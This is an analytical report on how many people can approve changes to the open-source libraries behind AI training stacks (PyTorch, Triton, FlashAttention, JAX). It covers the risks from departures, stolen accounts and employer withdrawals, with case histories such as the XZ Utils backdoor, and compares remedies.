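FlashAttention shares people with PyTorch too. Driss Guessous, for example, used to maintain PyTorch's nested tensors. Two current PyTorch maintainers, Jane Xu and Xiaobing Zhang, had each opened two FlashAttention pull requests by August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. They are the sort of people who could take over if FlashAttention needed help, though opening pull requests doesn't make them approvers.

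A script can easily make mistakes when looking for overlap between the lists. Triton's list has "Mario Lezcano-Casado" and PyTorch's has "Mario Lezcano", so a script that looked for identical names would miss him. It would, however, match Peter Bell, even though he is no longer active in PyTorch. PyTorch's list also gives Alban Desmaison's account as both "albanD" and "alband". GitHub ignores capitalization in usernames, but a case-sensitive script would count him as two people.

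Overlap has little effect on the total. In the worked example, counting the two people twice would have raised the risk only from 4.8% to 5.0%. Overlap matters more when something happens to one of these people, because one stolen account can give an attacker access to two projects, and one resignation can leave both short of approvers.

### A PyTorch stack

This estimate is for a training run on NVIDIA GPUs that uses PyTorch, Triton, FlashAttention and NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. It leaves out other software the run would need, such as LLVM, the operating system and NVIDIA's drivers.

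The best starting point for PyTorch is its public list of maintainers. The list should roughly match the real permissions, because PyTorch asks anyone adding a build maintainer to update both the list and the merge_rules file. The 25 modules counted earlier have 45 active maintainers between them. Nine other modules, including gradients, CUDA and TorchInductor, were not counted, and would add about 16 people if they have the same average number of maintainers.

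PyTorch named all seven core maintainers and their employers when Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki joined the group. Five worked at Meta, one at NVIDIA and one at the AI company Fireworks.ai. Three of the seven are already among the 45, and adding the other four brings the total to about 65.

Two of the five at Meta, Soumith Chintala and Shulga, have since left the company, but neither lost his role simply by leaving. Chintala remained lead until 2 May 2026, when the core maintainers met and chose Desmaison, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. An account of PyTorch's leadership based on Meta's staff list would therefore have been wrong for about six months after Chintala announced his departure.

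Even 65 may be far too low, because it leaves out the Meta team whose members could approve any change in 2022. The rule may have changed since then, and the team's size isn't public, but there are two ways to make a rough estimate. Meta's PyTorch group published 11 roadmaps for the first half of 2026. If 15 engineers worked on each, that would be 165 people. The second estimate and the first are similar. Meta employed 31% of the people in the 2022 collaboration network that Osborne and colleagues mapped, and 31% of the 583 contributors to version 2.15 would be about 180 people. The table uses 165 and assumes that 15 of them are already on the maintainer list.

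Further evidence suggests that 45 is too low. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pytorch / pytorch issue stats*, from November 2025, names 16 people with a formal role in the repository who were especially active in opening issues and pull requests, and only three of them are among the 45. Many of the other 13 may be unable to approve anything, but one is the core reviewer whom Edward Yang proposed for that role.

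| Input | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch maintainers | 45 | 65 | Low measured in June 2026; high inferred |
| Others in Meta's team | 0 | 150 | Unknown |
| Triton approvers | 9 | 25 | Low measured from lists of 2024 and 2025; high inferred from GitHub roles |
| FlashAttention approvers | 5 | 10 | Low inferred; high unknown |
| CUTLASS approvers | 5 | 20 | Low unknown; high inferred from its suggested citation |
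| People counted twice | −1 | −4 | Low measured; high inferred |
| **Total approvers** | **63** | **266** | |

The low figure for Triton is made up of the eight core maintainers and the maintainer of its AMD backend. The low figure for FlashAttention is made up of Tri Dao and the four accounts with a formal role in August 2025. Where the table has "unknown", the number is a guess.

At the placeholder rate of 0.1%, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one approver in a given year is about 6% for 63 approvers and 23% for 266. If each project required two approvals, the chance of compromising enough people to approve a change would be about 0.1% and 2%. Going from 63 to 266 approvers therefore raises the risk about fourfold under a one-approval rule but about 20-fold under a two-approval rule, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. This gives a project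 that adopts a two-approval rule good reason to keep its list of approvers short.

Thirteen of the 45 PyTorch maintainers cover only code that the run may never use: the ONNX exporter, documentation, probability distributions, Intel's CPU library, AMD GPUs or support for external hardware. It would be reasonable to leave most of them out when considering accidental errors in the training calculation, but not deliberate attacks, because importing PyTorch also runs code from modules that the model doesn't use, including the ONNX exporter and probability distributions.

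Nobody appears to have published what share of changes each person approves in these projects, so this estimate of the number of main approvers relies on a guess about how many changes each approves per day. PyTorch had about 17,000 commits in the year to June 2026, or about 15,000 without the merge bot's. If the busiest approvers each accept one to five changes on each of 230 working days, it would take between 7 and 33 people to approve half of those 15,000 commits, or 7,500.

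The same calculation gives one to four people for Triton, where Ecosyste.ms counted 1,468 merged pull requests in a year. FlashAttention merges too few changes for reviewing speed to be a useful guide, but if only five people can approve them, at most three would be needed to approve half, even if all five did equal work. By the same reasoning, CUTLASS would need between 1 and 10. The total for the stack is between 10 and 50 main approvers, assuming no one serves in two projects. The pull request counts for PyTorch and Triton are measured, though Triton's is at least two years old. The reviewing speeds are assumptions, and a reviewer who handles long stacks of small changes could easily exceed five a day.

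The stall number is probably about 5 if the run needs FlashAttention, although losing Dao, or two or three others, could slow the project badly well before everyone had left. If the developer could accept a slower attention kernel, the smallest group whose members are publicly known would be Triton's group of nine. CUTLASS can't be compared because NVIDIA doesn't publish a list of its approvers.

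Triton could have a different problem if it lost only its lead, who confirms new core maintainers. Its rules include no way to replace the lead. The other seven could still approve code, but nobody would have clear authority to add more maintainers. OpenAI could presumably fix this quickly if it wanted to, so it is more a gap in the rules than a serious threat.

### A JAX stack

A JAX run can involve even more projects, though Google leads most of them. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) describes a core of four libraries: JAX, Flax for defining neural networks, Optax for updating their weights and Orbax for saving their state. The XLA compiler and Pathways, which coordinates the chips, sit below these libraries. Developers can write their own kernels in a JAX extension called Pallas or use finished ones, including a version of FlashAttention, from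 a library called Tokamax.

XLA can combine many operations without a hand-written kernel, so a JAX developer may depend less on a kernel library and more on the compiler. This removes one small team from the stack, but a mistake in the compiler can affect almost every operation in the run.

No public list shows who can approve changes to these projects. A very rough estimate for JAX can use the ratio of approvers to authors in PyTorch and Triton. PyTorch's 45 listed maintainers are 0.7% of its 6,318 committers, and the high figure of 25 approvers for Triton is 7.6% of the 330 authors in its 2024 record. At those percentages, JAX's 663 authors would include between 5 and 50 approvers.

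| Input | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX approvers | 5 | 50 | Inferred from PyTorch and Triton |
| XLA approvers | 10 | 100 | Unknown |
| Flax, Optax and Orbax approvers | 5 | 30 | Unknown |
| People counted twice | −5 | 0 | Unknown |
| **Total approvers** | **15** | **180** | |

At the placeholder rate, the chance of at least one compromise is between 1.5% and 16%. This range overlaps so much with the PyTorch stack's that it is unclear from these figures which stack has more approvers. The JAX figures may overstate the risk, because a stolen GitHub account might not be enough to get a change through Google's internal systems.

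JAX had 13,340 commits by about 2024, or roughly 2,400 a year since the project began in late 2018. At one to five approvals a day, two to six people could have handled half of them. There is no comparable figure for XLA. The stall number could be as low as 5 if the lowest guess for JAX is right, but a headcount means less here because Google can assign more engineers to a project at any time. Nearly all of the stack's approvers probably work for Google, so a single company decision could affect all of them, whether there are 15 or 180. Their shared employer is the most important fact about them, and it is easier to establish than their number.

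Counting approvers from GitHub would need a different method for each library. In JAX, a maintainer adds the "pull ready" label, which means "Ready for copybara import and testing" according to JAX's *Pull requests*, so the label helps identify reviewers. In Orbax, a program adds the same label to every new pull request before a team member has reviewed it. A script that treated the two labels alike would wrongly count that program as the reviewer of every Orbax pull request.

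Outside companies can delay a change to XLA without adding to the number of people who can approve one. After someone approves a change on GitHub, Google tests it with internal code from "Google and other hardware vendors", according to OpenXLA. If another vendor's code fails, the change may have to wait for a correction.

### How pinned versions change the answer

Most careful developers pin exact versions of the public projects' code, which affects whose approvals matter. The analysis so far has assumed that the newest code goes straight into a training run. If a run starts in January with a version from October, an account stolen in November can't affect it unless the developer updates during the run.

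Pinning a version mostly delays a developer's reliance on new approvals, since a developer that updates PyTorch once a year eventually takes in the same changes as one that updates every week. But if other users find half of all harmful changes within three months, a developer that always waits three months before adopting a version would avoid that half, and the 4.8% risk in the worked example would fall to 2.4%.

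A developer can use the pin to calculate its own exposure by listing the commits between the old version and the new one, collecting the approvers of each, and repeating this for every project in the stack. The result would show who approved the new code, which is more useful than a list of everyone who could have approved it. It would be incomplete for JAX and CUTLASS, whose internal approvals are not public.

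### Private forks

A developer can also keep its own modified copy of a project, called a fork, as Meta does with Triton. PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra* explains that OpenAI maintains the public version, which cannot accommodate all of Meta's feature requests, hardware-specific optimisations and urgent fixes. Meta also develops its own additions, including TLX and autoWS, on a schedule that doesn't always match OpenAI's. It uses AI agents to bring public changes into the fork and validates those changes at three levels.

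A fork like this raises the total number of approvers, because Meta's engineers can change the code as well as Triton's maintainers can. It also makes Meta less vulnerable to a stall in Triton's development. If OpenAI withdrew all eight core maintainers, Triton's open licence would let anyone continue the code, but Meta would already have a working version and people who knew how to change it.

The effect on harmful changes is less clear. A harmful change from the public version has to pass Meta's validation, but one that starts inside a fork may never be published, and outsiders can't count the people who could approve it. When an agent adapts a public change to fit the fork, the code that reaches Meta's models may also differ from the code that Triton's approvers read, so protection depends on how closely someone at Meta checks the result.

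Other developers' forks are harder to find. OpenAI's public fork of PyTorch dates from November 2020, nine months after the company adopted PyTorch as its standard framework (OpenAI, 2020). The fork was last updated in October 2021 and is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms. OpenAI may have stopped modifying PyTorch, or moved the work somewhere private. People also create forks on GitHub just to submit pull requests, so a fork doesn't prove that a company trained anything with it.

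### Developers' own reviews

The strongest protection would be for a developer's own engineers to read each public change before using it. PyTorch 2.15 came out eight weeks after the previous version and had 3,117 commits. At an hour per commit, reading them all would take 78 working weeks, or about ten people working full time for those eight weeks. One engineer updating the pinned version of PyTorch couldn't do this, but a frontier developer could easily afford ten reviewers. Finding ten who understand the code well enough would be harder, and the projects would be trying to hire the same people.

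If the developer reads only some of the changes, the benefit shrinks quickly. If its engineers read a tenth of them and notice half of the harmful ones they read, the risk falls only from 4.8% to about 4.6%. If they read everything and notice 90% of the harmful changes, it falls to about 0.5%. The 4.6% figure assumes that they choose changes at random, which is the worst case because a sensible team would start with the code that its models use.

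Some reviews happen before a change reaches the public project. Triton encourages people who contribute for a company to have senior colleagues review their work first. These reviews may improve the code a great deal, but they leave no approval on GitHub and don't protect against a company that wants to submit something harmful.

A few developers, such as Google with JAX and OpenAI with Triton, employ the people who approve the public code they use for training. Other developers rely on outside approvers. Iyer and Kilaru name Anthropic, xAI and Apple as users of JAX, but describe it as "one of the tools" they use, which could mean anything from a company's main framework to one team's preference.

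No frontier developer appears to publish the exact software versions it trains with, its changes to them, or how many people approve updates. It is reasonable to keep some of this private, because a list of versions would help an attacker. But a developer could publish how many approvers its stack has, and whether its own engineers review updates, without helping an attacker much.

### Which unknown matters most

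The membership of Meta's team is the largest source of uncertainty in the headcount, accounting for 150 of the 203 people separating the low and high totals for the PyTorch stack. PyTorch could resolve this by publishing the team's size and the files it can approve, without naming anyone.

The chance that any one approver is compromised is even less certain. With the low total of 63 approvers, an annual chance of 0.01% per person gives an overall risk of 0.6% a year, and a chance of 1% gives 47%. An exact count of approvers would barely narrow that range. In-house review is the next largest source of uncertainty, because a developer that reads everything carefully could cut its risk by a factor of ten, while the low and high headcounts differ by a factor of about four.

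The stall number depends on whether the developer could manage without FlashAttention. A company that has already tested a substitute can answer this in a day, but one that hasn't may not know until it needs one.

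## What happens when approvers leave or are compromised, and what reduces the harm

The risk figures for the PyTorch and JAX stacks depend on guesses about how often attackers compromise approvers, and the earlier figures for departures were also guesses. Other open-source projects have had approvers leave or be compromised. Their histories aren't enough to calculate exact rates for PyTorch or Triton, but they give some idea of how often projects recover and which precautions would have helped.

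### How often projects lose their main developers

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,932 of the most popular projects on GitHub. The researchers calculated each project's bus factor once a year and looked for projects where every developer counted in it had stopped contributing at least a year before the latest commit. They counted a project as surviving if someone new later became one of its main developers.

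*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on a much larger sample. Its results are bleaker than the earlier ones, although its full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue.

| | Popular projects (2019) | Wider sample (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Selection | From the 500 most-starred in each of six languages | At least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
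| Lost all main developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Share of those that survived | 41% | 27% |
| Lost them and did not survive, as a share of all projects | 10% | 65% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of projects. A project with 20 stars may have few users who would notice if its only developer lost interest. The studies also seem to define a loss differently. In the 2019 study, a project whose sole developer finished it and stopped would not count as a loss, because nobody made a later commit. The 2024 study appears to treat anyone who goes a year without a commit as gone, which would include developers who finished their projects and people on long breaks. In the 2019 sample, 18% of the main developers had at some point returned after more than a year without a commit.

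Losing the original team is normal for a small project but still harmful, since nearly three-quarters of the projects in the larger sample found no replacement.

PyTorch has more in common with the popular projects, but even most of those were far smaller than PyTorch, and more than half had a bus factor of 1. Only two of the projects that lost all their main developers had more than four. Individual departures are therefore very unlikely to leave PyTorch without main developers, although they could leave one of its modules or a small kernel library without any.

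Of the popular projects that survived losing their main developers, 86% needed only one new main developer to recover, and in 59% at least one of the new main developers had contributed before the loss. But 36% waited more than a year for a replacement, which is a long time for a company in the middle of a training run.

Avelino and colleagues also heard from 33 of the people who had taken over. Seventeen said they did so because they used the software themselves, which was the most common reason. This is encouraging for FlashAttention, whose users include companies with engineers who could help. Five people said they had trouble because they lacked access to the main repository, in some cases because the old maintainers had gone and nobody was left to grant it.

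Both studies identify main developers from authorship, so they don't directly measure the loss of approvers. A project could lose its main authors and still have someone who approves changes, or keep its main authors and have no one left to approve changes.

### PyTorch's two changes of leadership

PyTorch's June 2026 list shows only emeritus maintainers for TorchText and TorchAudio, its text and audio libraries, in addition to the five core modules with no active maintainer. The list also includes nine retired modules. The survival studies have no category for retirement, in which maintainers deliberately close part of a project and users have to find a replacement.

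A company can lose a team leader without the project losing an approver. Soumith Chintala stepped down some time between 2020 and 2022 to work on robotics, then came back when three other leaders left. One of the three appears to have been Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whom PyTorch later listed as a core maintainer employed by Fireworks.ai. He could still approve changes after leaving Meta, but he could no longer run its PyTorch team, which needed Chintala back.

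Chintala planned his second departure for a year, starting with his manager in November 2024. By August 2025 he had concluded that seven colleagues were ready. They were solving hard technical, product and staffing problems without relying on him as they had in the past. When he announced his departure in November 2025, he contrasted this with 2020–2022 and wrote that "this time PyTorch is truly resilient".

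The formal handover to Alban Desmaison, one of the seven, came six months later, in May 2026. The core maintainers had a fallback procedure in an older version of PyTorch's governance rules, which lets 75% of them remove a lead and provides for a ranked-choice vote if the lead is removed or permanently unavailable. Triton's rules have no equivalent procedure.

Chintala had reasons to be generous about the people he was leaving behind, but later events fit his account. PyTorch has continued to release a new version about every two months, and no public dispute over the leadership seems to have followed. However, the seven people he named appear to have been colleagues at Meta, so the succession reduced PyTorch's dependence on him but not on the company.

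### The XZ Utils attack

XZ Utils is a compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In 2021 it depended on one unpaid maintainer with little time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how an attacker took advantage of this:

1. In October 2021, the attacker sent a harmless change under a false name, and then kept doing useful work.
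2. In the spring of 2022, other accounts, probably also fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed for a new one.
3. By the end of December 2022, the attacker could add code directly. In March 2023 they began publishing releases.
4. In February 2024, the attacker added a backdoor that would let them run commands on other people's computers.

The Intercept (2024) reported that the attacker, as a co-maintainer, no longer needed anyone's approval. Part of the backdoor was in test files that looked like ordinary compressed data. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, so someone who read every change in the public repository would not have seen it. The backdoor reached development versions of Debian and Fedora before a developer outside the project found it. He made it public 34 days after the first infected release.

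For more than two years, the attacker behaved like a good new maintainer. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such behaviour is still hard to tell from that of a genuine, enthusiastic contributor. Common measures would not have helped either. The number of XZ maintainers rose from one to two, which anyone counting them would have recorded as an improvement.

Some of this could happen at PyTorch. Maintainers voting on a candidate would be judging a record of good work, like the one that deceived XZ's maintainer. PyTorch's reviewers are short of time too, and its release engineers, like XZ's, handle packages that most users never compare with the source code.

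Strangers complaining on a mailing list could not easily pressure OpenAI into giving someone control of Triton, because its maintainers are paid staff with colleagues to share the work and an employer that can hire more people. An attacker would also find it harder to join Google or OpenAI under a false name than to join a mailing list. Employment protects less against a real employee who is bribed or threatened.

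FlashAttention falls somewhere in between. Its informal rules and automated builds could let a harmful change reach users quickly. But its leading contributors publish papers under their own names and work with one another, which would make it harder for someone to keep up a false identity among them. The most vulnerable places are probably small parts of any project where one busy person would welcome help.

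### Attacks that need no approver's consent

Stealing credentials is much faster than earning trust. In May 2026, the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October, an attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories, according to Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

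The attacker then published a version that stole users' passwords and keys. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the attacker had used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. A recorded approval therefore doesn't prove that any person was involved.

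By April 2026, an attacker had taken over the account that publishes PyTorch Lightning, a training library built on PyTorch by a separate team. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* identifies versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as malicious and 2.6.1 as safe. An attacker who controls a publishing account can bypass the approvers. Even a careful count of approvers leaves out the people and programs that can publish a package.

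### When an employer withdraws

Company backing protects a project well when one person leaves, but only while the company keeps paying. At least two people who had taken over projects told Avelino and colleagues that abandonment was not a real concern for their project, because a company supported it.

The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional data from sensors, had a non-profit funder and six main developers. Five of them had stopped contributing by May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015. The funder also stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014. The timing doesn't prove that the developers left because the money ran out, but the case shows that a project can lose all its main developers even when it has six.

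Chainer is a clearer case from machine learning. Its developer, the Japanese company Preferred Networks, announced in December 2019 that it would move its own research to PyTorch and limit further work on Chainer to bug fixes and maintenance. Users could keep the code or switch to PyTorch, which was similar and growing. Today's PyTorch users would have a harder time finding a replacement of the same size.

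*Microsoft Shuts Down Python Founder's Core Team, CPython Team Disbanded* (Li, 2025) reports that Microsoft laid off members of a team responsible for most of the speed improvements in recent versions of Python. The headline says the team was disbanded, but the article says only that members of it were among those laid off. They lost their jobs even though the project they worked on was successful and widely used.

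Meta has made several large job cuts since PyTorch moved to a foundation. In October 2025 it cut about 600 AI jobs. Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions* lists AI infrastructure among the affected units but does not show that PyTorch staff lost their jobs. According to Fortune (2025), Meta argued in the internal memo that in a smaller team "each person will be more load-bearing". A smaller team may make decisions faster, but relying more on each person also lowers the bus factor.

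In April 2026, Meta told staff it planned to lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of the company, according to Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026). *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had also explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped.

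Where a company makes layoffs matters as much as how many it makes, so a company-wide percentage is a poor guide to the risk to a particular module. Suppose three people maintain a module and all work for the same company. If the company lays off 10% of its staff at random, the chance that all three lose their jobs is about 0.1³, or 0.1%. If it lays off 60% of their team at random, the chance is about 0.6³, or 22%. Managers don't choose at random, though, and Meta's might spare the PyTorch team because the company's own models need PyTorch.

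The people who lose their jobs can remain PyTorch maintainers, but their next employers may not give them time to review changes.

### What each remedy costs

No single precaution covers departures, harmful changes and an employer's withdrawal.

| Remedy | Helps most against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unused rights | Stolen accounts | Former maintainers need longer to return |
| Requiring two approvals | One stolen account or one deceived approver | Reviewers' time |
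| Approvers at different employers | An employer's withdrawal, or a breach at one company | Rivals have to cooperate |
| Paid co-maintainers | Departures and overwork | Salaries, and reliance on whoever pays |
| Review and delay by each AI developer | Harmful changes from any source | Repeated work and later fixes |

**Removing unused rights** is the easiest measure. The project behind Foreman, a tool for managing servers, removed access from 21 people who had left, according to its *Github Permissions & Teams cleanup*. Of the 85 who remained, 33 had not been active recently, so about half of the original 106 were not using their access. At the placeholder rate of 0.1% per person, cutting the list from 106 to the 52 active people would lower the annual chance of at least one compromise from 10% to 5%.

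A project has to decide what counts as inactive. In *Removing inactive Core maintainers to reduce risk* (2023), the maintainers of Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, chose a limit of one year. One developer argued that opening a pull request should not count as activity, because it requires no special access. This is the better rule for a security measure, because someone can go on contributing without the power to approve.

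PyTorch's older governance rules let each module set the limit. The public list marks many people as emeritus, but that doesn't prove their approval has stopped counting. An analyst could compare the emeritus names with merge_rules in minutes, but not with the membership of Meta's team, which is hidden.

Former maintainers are also best able to help after someone leaves. One returned to PyTorch's distributed training module in 2026. Projects should therefore make it easy for former maintainers to get their approval rights back, after checking that the request doesn't come from someone who has stolen the account.

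**Requiring two approvals** would do most to stop an attacker who controls one account, as the worked example in the previous section showed. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends review by several people so that users don't have to trust a single maintainer. But a second approval helps much less if one attacker can give both. The XZ attacker seems to have run several false identities, and hid code in files that few people would read closely. The LiteLLM attacker had a token that controlled every repository.

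Requiring a second approval would also take more reviewer time, and PyTorch already has too few reviewers. At an hour per commit, a second review of every commit in PyTorch 2.15 would occupy about ten people full time. If PyTorch required a second approval only for the most sensitive tenth, which could include changes to gradients, the release scripts and merge_rules itself, one person could do it. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because an attacker could look for a way in through the other nine-tenths.

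Having **approvers at different employers** is the only remedy in the table aimed directly at a company's withdrawal. The strictest version would require someone outside the largest employer to approve every change. PyTorch could not do that soon, because people outside Meta approve about 15% of its changes in the middle estimate and would have to approve nearly seven times as many.

Triton could gain more from a smaller step. OpenAI could give one engineer at AMD and one at Meta the full powers of a core maintainer, so that two people with authority over the whole project would remain if OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI would give up some control and might have to discuss features for unreleased hardware or models with competitors. Meta managed a similar change at PyTorch by starting with modules that mattered little to its own work.

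**Paid co-maintainers** would have addressed the condition that made XZ vulnerable. Its maintainer described it as an unpaid hobby project, and an offer of help was hard to refuse. Among the projects here, FlashAttention is the most obvious candidate for this funding. Several companies could each pay for part of an engineer's time, so that the work would continue if one stopped paying. The engineer should mainly review code, because new features would add to what others have to check.

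Payment alone does not make someone trustworthy, and each new approver is another account to protect. Money has also not always been available. An older version of PyTorch's governance page says the project did not offer grants to independent developers, though it was looking for ways to support them.

**Review and delay by each AI developer** require no one else's permission and can catch a malicious package that never went through the approvers. Waiting a week before adopting new versions would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM package, which was available for two hours, but not the XZ backdoor, which was discovered after 34 days. Waiting two months would have avoided both.

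But waiting works only if someone else uses the new version and looks closely enough to find the problem. Companies that benefit from the delay could help by testing new releases on isolated machines and publishing what they find. They should also compare each release with the source code, since part of the XZ attack was only in the release archive. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, where reviewers check that one change instead of the whole new version.

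### What OpenSSF Scorecard rewards

A company choosing which projects to support may look at OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation. It runs automated checks on a project's public repository, scores each check from 0 to 10 and combines the scores into a weighted average. Several checks are relevant here, but none measures how concentrated approvals are among reviewers.

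The code review check measures whether recent changes had a reviewer, so a project can score well even if the same person approves everything. A separate check covers GitHub's protection settings for the main branch and gives more credit for requiring two reviewers than one. This second check is less suited to PyTorch, which enforces its approval rule with its own bot and merge_rules file rather than with GitHub's settings alone.

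Scorecard also rewards projects with recent contributors from at least three organisations, which it identifies from GitHub profiles. It doesn't measure each organisation's share, so a project in which one company wrote 71% of the commits, as Meta did in PyTorch's history up to 2024, could receive the same score as one in which three companies contributed equally. The check also looks at who writes code, not who approves it, so a project could get full marks for its outside contributors even if Google approved every change.

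Another check gives higher scores to projects with recent activity. It helps find abandoned projects, but XZ would probably have looked better maintained in the year before the backdoor because the attacker was answering messages, merging changes and publishing releases.
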